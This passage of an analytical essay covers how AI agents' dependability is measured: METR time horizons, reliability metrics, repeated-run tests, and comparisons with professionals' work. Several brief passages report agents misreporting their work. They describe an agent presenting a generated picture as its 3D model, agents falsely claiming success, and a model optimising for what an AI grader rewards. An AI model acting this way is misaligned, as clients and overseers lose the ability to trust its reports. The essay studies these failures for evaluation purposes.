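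Small differences in slope also change the projected dates a lot. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on the original tasks at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is 0.87 in the formula used here. If Claude Opus 4.6 kept its 12-hour horizon but had that slope, its 99% horizon would be 3.6 minutes instead of 19 seconds. It would then need about 7 more doublings to reach eight hours instead of 10.6, and at 131 days per doubling it would get there 15 months sooner. With a slope of 1.5, it would need fewer than four. Training that made agents more reliable on easy work could therefore bring them to the professional standard years sooner, even if it didn't extend their 50% horizons and so didn't show up on METR's main chart.

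### How much the modelling choices matter

In one March 2026 test of its own assumptions, METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Oddly, this lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, while nearly doubling its 80% horizon to over 2 hours.

The horizon fell because the logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. If an agent succeeds on only 90% of tasks where a steep curve predicts 99.9%, the steep curve fits poorly, so the fitting procedure produces a flatter one. A flatter curve crosses 80% at shorter tasks and 50% at longer ones. Removing the careless failures made the curve steep again. On the altered data, the 99% horizon would be nearly 4 minutes, about twelve times the original 19 seconds. A few careless failures on trivial tasks can therefore change the 99% estimate more than a year of progress changes the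 50% estimate.

Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Where researchers had to estimate a time, only about 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR estimated the effect of these errors by adding more random error to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this correction lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised the 80% horizon to 76 minutes. The correction is very uncertain. METR says the true reduction in the 50% horizon could be anywhere from zero to 60%, and Zhao shows that the procedure over-corrects for some kinds of timing error.

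METR also fitted about a dozen alternative curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Nearly all of these changes stay within the published confidence intervals, largely because those intervals are wide. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of research problems.

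When METR compared the curves on tasks left out of the fitting, a logistic curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with their own tests, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. Most of the differences in slope between models, including the unusually flat curve of Claude Opus 4.6, are therefore probably noise.

The best available version of the calculation applies the shared slope to METR's figures, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 horizons of about 8.4 hours at 50%, 96 minutes at 80% and 2 minutes at 99%. If GPT-6 Astra, with a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, has the same slope of 0.84, its 99% horizon is around 10 minutes. Reaching eight hours at 99% would then take 5.6 more doublings, until mid-2028 at the present pace or early 2030 at 207 days per doubling. These dates are for the kind of software task METR uses, and they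 assume that a curve fitted mostly to the middle of the data is also accurate at high success rates.

### Disagreement even at 80%

Analysts who used similar methods on METR's data have reached very different estimates of the 80% horizon, even though it should be much easier to estimate. Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty. Its success rate can be at most 20 percentage points higher on an easier task of the same length, but up to 80 points lower on a harder one. If it succeeds 95% of the time on an easy task, 80% on an average one and 20% on a hard one, its average success rate is 65%. After allowing for this variation, Moss estimated the leading model's 80% horizon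 at about 6 minutes.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that its curve already includes the easy and hard tasks at each length, so it is closer to the average over all tasks than to a task of average difficulty. Moss accepted that the post had misdescribed METR's method. Alex Barry, who wrote the March study, had built a similar statistical model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. Barry suspects that Moss's model treated errors in the researchers' time estimates as real differences in difficulty.

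Barry's explanation is plausible, though neither side has shown that it accounts for the whole gap. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's published figure was then 42 minutes and Moss's was about 5. Doubling METR's would give 84. The effect on forecast dates is smaller, because a tenfold error shifts them by only 3.3 doubling times. Assuming steady exponential growth, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 or October 2030, depending on which of Moss's two definitions of 80% success is used.

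### Nobody has measured 99%

METR expects the trend at a 99% success rate to resemble the trends at other rates, while Marcus objects that nobody knows. They agree that data is lacking, since Kwa and colleagues wrote in the original paper that they could not confidently measure horizons at success rates such as 95%.

METR's case rests on the near-identical doubling times at 50% and 80%, and work on a separate set of tasks supports it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI agents can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both success rates. By February 2026 it had revised the 80% figure to 4.7 months. AISI also calculated that METR's own 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, almost exactly as fast as the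 50% horizon. This is good evidence that the slope has not changed much, so dependable performance has kept up with average performance, at least up to an 80% success rate.

The pattern could break down at higher success rates if agents fail a fixed share of tasks whatever their length. An agent that failed 1.5% of tasks this way, because it misread an instruction or a tool crashed, would have no 99% horizon, though its 50% horizon could double on schedule for years and its 80% horizon would hardly be affected. METR's curve with a built-in failure rate of 0.5%, which rules out any horizon at 99.9%, predicted unseen results about as well as the ordinary curve. The existing data therefore can't show whether agents have such a minimum failure rate.

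Marcus is right that the 99% trend is unknown, but the objection is not a reason to expect it to stall. The minimum error rate can fall as models improve, and people have one too. METR's expectation is a sensible default for the pace of improvement at 99%, but it doesn't help estimate the level, and forecasting when agents will be dependable enough requires both.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the 228 it had for all lengths together. As with the ceiling on serious errors, the number depends on the confidence required. Completing all 300 gives 95% confidence that the agent's success rate is above 99%. If the agent fails once, the same confidence requires 473 tasks, and if it fails twice, 628. Even an agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing all 300, so a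 good agent can easily fail the test by bad luck.

The tasks must also be free of errors. If 2% of them are broken or have wrong answer keys, a perfect agent scores 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. The tasks must be varied too, or the collection may leave out the kind of task that an agent fails in real use.

Tests on short tasks could settle part of the argument about curves. On 300 ten-minute tasks, a constant chance of failure predicts that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail about 3, while the logistic curve predicts 22 failures and the Weibull 25. Timing one expert on each task would take 50 hours and cost about $7,000 at the hourly rate in METR's cost comparison. Telling the logistic from the Weibull is much harder, because even on 300 tasks of 20 seconds each, they predict about 3 and 5 failures. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart where failures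 are as rare as one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

Testing the eight-hour requirement itself would be far more expensive. One successful expert attempt at each of 300 eight-hour tasks would cost about $345,000, and perhaps twice that if experts again failed half the time. An employer interested in only one kind of job can avoid most of this expense. For example, an accounting firm could run an agent on 300 varied past tax returns whose correct figures it already knows, without timing anyone.

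## Measuring whether an agent is dependable

Two agents can both succeed in 70% of their attempts and be very different to employ. Suppose one always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has a 70% chance on every task, every time. An ordinary test, which runs each task once, gives both the same score. Running each task eight times separates them:

| | Always the same 70% of tasks | 70% chance on every task |
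|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| Pass^8: tasks solved in all eight attempts | 70% | 6% |
| Pass@8: tasks solved in at least one attempt | 70% | 99.99% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

The last row is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The value for a task is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

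A business that wants to leave work unchecked could use the first agent. A few repeated trials would show which jobs it can do, provided new jobs resemble the ones tested, and a person could do the rest. The business couldn't leave any job unchecked with the second agent, because it will eventually fail at all of them. The second agent is more useful when a computer can easily check the result, since the agent can keep trying until a result passes.

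### Four kinds of dependability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge a system. Besides good average performance, engineers there want consistency (the same behaviour under the same conditions), robustness (tolerance of changed conditions), predictability (a warning when failure is likely) and safety (limited harm when something fails). The Princeton team turned these into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1:

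| Dimension | What the test compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes of repeated runs | Average of (2p − 1)² |
| | Types of action, and their order (two measures) | 1 − average difference between pairs of runs |
| | Cost and time | e^(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation ÷ mean |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests (three measures) | Success under the change ÷ ordinary success, at most 1 |
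| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success had higher confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity in tasks with a broken rule |

In the Brier score, c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which tasks to check because its discrimination is 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

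The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score standing for predictability. Safety has its own score, which subtracts the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a separate limit that an agent must meet, and keep it out of the average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get an excellent average. The scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* support this reasoning, because adding safety to the average would raise the overall score of all 15 agents listed.

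Even the separate safety score can be falsely reassuring. One agent on the tracker has a safety score of 0.97, although it broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with a harm score of 0.47. The worst violations, such as deleting data, also have only four times the severity weight of the mildest, whereas one mistake on a tax return can easily cost a thousand times as much as another.

### Fifteen models on two tests

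The Princeton study ran two tests on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 24 months from early 2024. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

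Each agent attempted every task five times, and the team also tried five rewordings of each request, written to resemble hurried typing. In separate runs, the team introduced tool faults and changed the format of dates, field names and other data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model graded any rule-breaking. The team switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's answers where the model allowed it, but repeated runs still differed because of small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic.

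Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The final version of the study added newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors. They were also slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The newest model in the study is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so it has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

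How far reliability lags behind accuracy is hard to put in one number. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported from the preprint that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on GAIA, the general test, and a seventh as fast on customer service. In the final version, reliability still lags, but those ratios no longer hold. It shows moderate gains on customer service and almost none on GAIA. Between the two versions, the team added models, corrected its consistency formula and stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a file or online.

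Agents improved least at knowing when they will fail. Calibration got better, especially in Claude models, but on τ-bench most agents' confidence did not distinguish the tasks they got right from those they got wrong. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than chance. The most accurate agent on the tracker has a discrimination score of 0.54, tied for the lowest of all 15 agents.

Rewording a request did more damage than breaking the tools, possibly because the agent saw few of the faults. The test program gave 20% of tool calls a fault, but according to the study's published pseudocode, the program itself then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent would have seen a fault in about 2% of calls. That may also be why most scores for fault tolerance are close to 1.

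### Whether reliability has stalled

Rabanser and colleagues describe the flat trend as an industry-wide plateau, but whether it is one depends partly on what the overall score measures. They designed the metrics to be independent of accuracy, yet accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents on the tracker. Most of this correlation comes from the Brier score, which is used to measure predictability. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task gets a Brier score of 0.19 + 0.8 × accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, its predictability rises from 0.59 to 0.83, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

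Outcome consistency has the opposite problem, because an agent that fails every time gets a perfect score. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80, higher than many much better agents. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task and that chance rises from 10% to 90%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 and then climbs back to 0.64. A chart with only the two end points would show no progress, even though the agent's pass^5 would have risen from 0.001% to 59%.

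Rabanser and colleagues respond to the criticism that measuring reliability is redundant by arguing that accuracy makes it unnecessary only when accuracy is perfect, and that equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. The tracker's data support this argument, since two agents with accuracy of about 28% have predictability scores of 0.59 and 0.46. The individual measures are therefore useful for choosing between agents, but the overall score is poorly suited to determining when progress levels off.

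Neither test is much like professional work. GAIA consists of questions with short answers, which people get right more than 90% of the time. The τ-bench test used so few tasks that each one accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. Each test also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and the team has not yet tested products such as Claude Code. The results are good evidence that agents can be erratic on simple jobs, but they can't establish how dependable an agent would be on a week of accounting.

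It is also debatable whether varied behaviour is a fault. An accountant who checks the invoices before the bank statements one quarter and after them the next is no less reliable if the return is right, though an auditor who must be able to follow the procedure may disagree. Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users should leave action sequences out of the score. Leaving them out changes no agent's overall score on the tracker by more than about 0.02, so including them doesn't explain the slow rise.

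A slow rise is different from a ceiling. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, point out that the trend in their preprint, extended in a straight line, would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. If a score rose from 0.75 to 0.85 in two years, a straight line would reach 1 three years later. If the shortfall instead kept shrinking by the same proportion every two years, the score would take about nine more years to reach 0.985. Both paths keep rising, and two years of noisy data are not enough to tell them apart.

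They also argue that agents could do high-stakes work unsupervised on the strength of accuracy alone only if they were 99.9% to 99.999% accurate, and doubt that agents are on track for that. Many professions don't meet that standard either, and an employer who has set a success rate and a limit on serious errors for one job may need much lower accuracy.

### Other repeated tests

In October, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues repeated a harder test, Agents' Last Exam, for *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026). The test consists of long professional tasks from 11 fields, and scripts grade the results against experts' reference work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five runs on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them all five times. Its overall pass rate of 19.3% implies that it passed the 12 less consistent tasks about 40% of the time.

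Five runs were too few to measure how inconsistent the agent was. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 again on 50 of the same tasks, the results for 23 (46%) moved between pass, partial credit and fail, compared with about 13 predicted from the first round. Newer models were more consistent, but results still moved on 18% of those 50 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22% for Claude Opus 5.

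The study also used public results from Terminal-Bench, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. A task that an agent passed in the recorded run and in all the repeats counts as dependable:

| Model | Tasks passed in the recorded run | Tasks passed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 34 |
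| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 22 |

Between the two GPT versions, the number of tasks passed every time more than tripled, while the number passed in the recorded run roughly doubled. This is hard to reconcile with a plateau in dependable work, although the companies that submitted the runs chose their own scaffolds and settings. Claude Fable 5.1 passed almost as many tasks as Claude Opus 5.5 in the recorded run, but it failed about half of those tasks at least once when they were repeated. A buyer who compared only the recorded runs would miss this difference.

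Comparing pass^k with average success also shows roughly which of the two imaginary agents a real one resembles. Pass^k would equal the average raised to the power k if every task were equally risky, and the average itself if the agent always solved the same tasks. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay arguing that AI will probably remain unreliable, reports that GPT-5.5 had an average of about 37% on a banking test and a pass^4 of about 21%. Its pass^4 would have been about 2% if every task were equally risky, so most of its successes come from tasks it solves dependably.

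Arachne also reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scores about 78% on TaxBench, a test built from real clients' tax questions, with a pass^5 of about 29%. The pass^5 figure equals 0.78 to the fifth power after rounding, which would be unlikely if it came from counting repeated runs, because real tasks vary in difficulty. Whoever produced it may have calculated it from the average instead, in which case the true pass^5 could be much higher.

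A wrong answer that comes out the same every time looks trustworthy. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* found that even the best model completed only 52% of routine business tasks reliably. It reports that a retry usually produces the same mistake, that rival companies' models make it too, and that the agent still claims success. Toloka sells data to AI developers and so has an interest in the problem, but Sediqin and colleagues also found false reports of success. On 97 tasks, they confirmed 17 by Claude Opus 5 and 55 by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model that falsely reports success may have no record of having failed, but an employer who relied on the report would be misled either way.

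*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests agents under changed conditions. It combines repeats, rewordings and tool faults in one measure, the chance of passing all k runs at a given level of rewording and a given level of faults. Combining them matters because a real customer may phrase a request badly on the day the booking system is slow. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when requests included irrelevant details and mid-task corrections as well as new wording. Failures rose almost fourfold, from 5 to 19 in 160 runs, yet Princeton's formula still gives a high robustness score of 0.91. For an agent that rarely fails, the ratio of failures is much more informative than the ratio of successes.

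In Gupta's test the agents had to deal with the faults themselves. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47, and one with an added step for reflecting on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. The test ran only 20 tasks, twice each, and used models that are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. But they suggest that fault tolerance is further from solved when the agent actually meets the faults.

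### A measurement protocol

An employer can adapt these methods to one job. For the sales-tax return, the material would be past returns with known correct figures, including the awkward quarters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a testing protocol for financial agents, sets minimum results before any runs start and reports each measure separately, so that a good average can't make up for a dangerous weakness. A reasonable procedure is then:

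1. Run each return at least five times from a fresh start, spread over several days, and report both the average and pass^5. Outcome consistency needs care with so few runs. An agent with a 70% chance on every task has a true score of 0.16 but would average 0.33 over five.
2. Write several versions of each request, as real owners would, with typos and details in a different order. A second person should confirm that they all ask for the same thing. Report the failure rate for the original and the reworded requests side by side.
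3. Make tools fail where the agent will see it: a time-out, a half-empty bank statement, a renamed column. Record whether the agent recovers, stops and reports the problem, or carries on with invented figures.
4. Collect the agent's confidence before anyone grades the return. Then sort the returns by confidence and find the failure rate among those the agent would have filed without asking. This matters more to the owner than calibration over all returns.
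5. Have an accountant grade each failure by what it would cost, in dollars, and list the worst ones individually.

The accountant should look at the whole record of each run as well as the finished return. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of methods, recommends this because an agent's reliability depends on how it acts throughout a task. For example, an agent that skips an identity check can still produce a correct result if the customer is who they claim to be, but skipping the check will eventually give a thief access.

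Anyone who changes the model, the instructions or the tools should repeat the tests, since any of these can change the results.

### How many runs a 1% failure rate takes

As with the 99% horizon, about 300 independent runs without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but that test rejects many good agents. Allowing a few failures makes it longer but fairer:

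| Independent runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the agent fails 1 in 200 | Chance of passing if the agent fails 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 55% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 87% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% | 98% |

Estimating an agent's failure rate takes more runs than showing that it is below a limit. If the true rate is 1%, narrowing the estimate to between 0.5% and 1.5% takes about 1,500 runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rewording the tasks doubles the rate from 1% to 2%, an evaluator needs about 2,300 runs with the original wording and another 2,300 with the rewordings.

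All of these numbers hold only if runs are independent, and repeats of the same task aren't. Suppose a firm runs 60 returns five times each and sees no failures in 300 runs. If the agent's failures depend entirely on the return, the four extra runs of each add no information, and the firm can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 4.9%. In Sediqin and colleagues' first set of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, differences between tasks made up 78% of the variation in scores. If the same held for the returns, the 300 runs would be equivalent to about 73 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 4%.

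The firm should therefore run as many different returns as it can find, once each, to estimate the failure rate. It should also run a smaller number many times to find out whether the agent fails on the same returns every time or only intermittently. A small practice might take years to accumulate the 299 returns, so it would have to pool records with other firms or accept a weaker guarantee.

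## Comparing finished work with a professional's

A logo, a floor plan or a sales presentation has no answer key, unlike a tax return for which an accounting firm already knows the correct figures. To test agents on such work, researchers give them a job that a professional has already done, then ask people to compare the two results. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which graders judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

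### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells data to AI developers, built a test of this kind from 240 projects, most of which clients had paid for (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The team recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork. Half of the projects had taken more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

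The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including video, architecture, product design, game development, audio and data analysis. The researchers left out jobs that require talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting to see whether the work succeeds, which makes the index easier than freelance work as a whole. They also left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs, which makes the index harder.

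An agent receives the client's brief and any accompanying files. In one project, it has to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company to fit a recorded voiceover. At launch, agents were instructed not to ask questions. Three trained graders then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) puts the full panel of graders at 40. Each of the three decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work, and the majority verdict counts. The graders forgive minor flaws in the agent's work if the freelancer's has similar ones.

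The graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it sounds. The best agent at launch passed only 2.5% of projects, and two graders who each passed 2.5% at random would agree 95% of the time. The team's own checks are better evidence. The team re-examined every success, and when it regraded 50 randomly chosen projects, it found no good work that graders had wrongly failed. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents improve, because a near miss is harder to judge than an empty file.

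The 2.5% at launch came from an agent called Manus. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, with 15.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That is 99 of the 240 projects, up from 6 a year earlier. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 21.3% and 20.8%.

Better models account for only part of the rise, because the agents were also given more resources. At launch, the average attempt cost $2.34. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes budgets of $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours of running time and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised the work, and the first revised it until the second agent approved it or the money ran out. The gain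 is still real, because an employer could set up the same arrangement.

### From broken files to near misses

Many of the failures at launch were basic. Across roughly 400 evaluations, graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. A submission could have several of these faults. One agent made an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next.

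The July update gives examples of failures but no new percentages. The examples suggest that agents now tend to hand over complete work that has serious flaws on closer inspection. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but its prongs were crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, supposedly of its 3D model, that it had made with an image generator. The actual model was malformed. A client would notice a corrupt file immediately, but might not discover that the picture was fake until a builder asked for the model.

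Flaws like these also fool automated graders. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match the human graders on four earlier models. It then tried the judge on two newer ones:

| Model | Success rate by human graders | Success rate by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it is useful for comparing them. But it is a poor guide to how much of their work a client would accept, because detecting the fake picture requires opening the 3D file in the right program, and AI judges are as bad at that as the agents they grade. Training may make this worse. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

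### Single office tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary office work. It selects 44 occupations within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, choosing those that people do mainly on computers and that earn the most in total wages. They include lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and software developers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. A typical task is to produce one document, spreadsheet or slide deck, and the tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The published scores come from 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation.

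The model gets a full written request with any reference files and has one attempt. Experts in the same occupation then compare its work with a professional's without being told which is which. They spend over an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time, compared with roughly 50% expected from guessing.

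When GDPVAL launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate against professionals' work, at 47.6%. OpenAI's models had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that the rate had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

Later results are harder to compare with professionals. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but the gain doesn't show how close either model is to a professional. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, on which Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a rating of 1890. This rating ranks models and is not a win-or-tie rate against professionals. The best models of late 2026 would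 probably score well above 70.9% on the original test.

### Why the two tests disagree

In 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat the professional in 39.0% of comparisons on GDPval and on 1.7% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks.

The kinds of work tested explain much of the difference between results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval consists largely of the reports, spreadsheets and presentations that language models are good at, while the Remote Labor Index excludes most writing and includes a lot of video and 3D design, so neither is a fair sample of all professional work.

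Whole projects also have more parts that can go wrong. Most GDPval tasks require a single file. One apartment project in the Remote Labor Index requires three bathroom designs with several pictures each, six furniture layouts, 3D models, and separate plans for lighting, electrics and floors. A client who finds any one of these unusable will reject the package. Small risks compound, as they do across the cells of a spreadsheet, so an agent that gets each of 12 independent parts right 90% of the time completes only 28% of projects.

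The same arithmetic can produce sudden jumps in the score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the index and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. If every project had 12 equally risky parts, the success rate on each part would have risen from about 87% to 93%. At 98% on each part, the agent would complete 78% of projects.

The length of Remote Labor Index projects doesn't seem to explain why models do worse on them than on GDPval tasks. The projects take people about four times as long on average, and win-or-tie rates on GDPval do fall as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index stays flat or rises slightly with the time a project took the freelancer. For example, models can't yet transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons measured on software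 tasks therefore may not apply to a mixture of professions.

Both tests overstate agents' abilities by giving them all the information they need. In one experiment, OpenAI cut its requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the reference files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* likewise found that models did less well in occupations that depend on inferring what a client means but doesn't say.

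### What a win-or-tie rate leaves out

A rate of 50% sounds like equality with professionals, but whether it is depends on how often graders call a tie. Suppose two equally good professionals do the same tasks and graders call a tie in a fraction T of comparisons. Each wins half of the rest, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

T + (1 − T) ÷ 2 = (1 + T) ÷ 2

An AI whose work equals the professional's would win or tie 55% of comparisons if 10% are ties, and 65% if 30% are ties. On the Remote Labor Index, any version that satisfies the brief as well as the original counts as a tie, so a second competent freelancer might score far above 50%. Neither paper reports how a second professional would do.

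The rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. OpenAI asked other experts to look again at a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 26% were bad enough to be unusable. In 23% of cases the second expert preferred GPT-5's version after all, which leaves about 48% that were usable but worse than the professional's. The table applies those shares to 1,000 pieces of work, first at GPT-5's rate and then for an imaginary model that wins or ties 80% of the time:

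| Result | GPT-5, 39% win-or-tie | Imaginary model, 80% win-or-tie |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the professional's | 390 | 800 |
| Usable but worse | 293 | 96 |
| Experts disagreed about which was better | 140 | 46 |
| Unusable | 159 | 52 |
| Catastrophic | 18 | 6 |

GPT-5 looks better than its headline rate suggests, because around 70–80% of its work was usable. But it also looks more dangerous, because even the hypothetical model produces six catastrophes per 1,000 tasks, while the limit for the sales-tax return is one serious error in 1,000. If each catastrophe cost $50,000, the expected loss would be $300 per task, most of the $361 that an expert's time costs on an average GDPval task. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out such mistakes.

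A better model's losses might be milder than GPT-5's, or they might be mostly disastrous ones if the easy mistakes disappear first. A buyer should ask any developer who advertises an 80% rate to break down the other 20% by severity. The wins need checking too, because OpenAI's experts re-examined only losses, and a polished report with a hidden error can win a comparison. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation.

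Graders may also reward appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 led GDPval at launch partly because of its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 was stronger at following instructions and calculating correctly. A client who needed a correct valuation might reasonably have chosen GPT-5 despite its lower score. AA-Briefcase, a 2026 test of long office projects, rates analysis and presentation separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had better analysis but worse presentation than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

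Even an agent that truly ties with a professional has matched only one person's submission. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that professionals commonly check their own work or have a supervisor review it. Suppose 10% of first drafts contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, the average rate that Panko gives for spreadsheets. Then 4% of approved work contains a serious error, and the work of an agent that matches the first drafts contains one two and a half times as often. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the standard of approved work, because most of its freelance versions had satisfied a paying client. However, those freelancers may have had several rounds of comments from the client, and the agent has none.

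### Whether a plateau would show

Graders' mistakes can stop win-or-tie rates well short of 100%. Suppose one version is truly better in every GDPval comparison, and each expert recognises it with probability a. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

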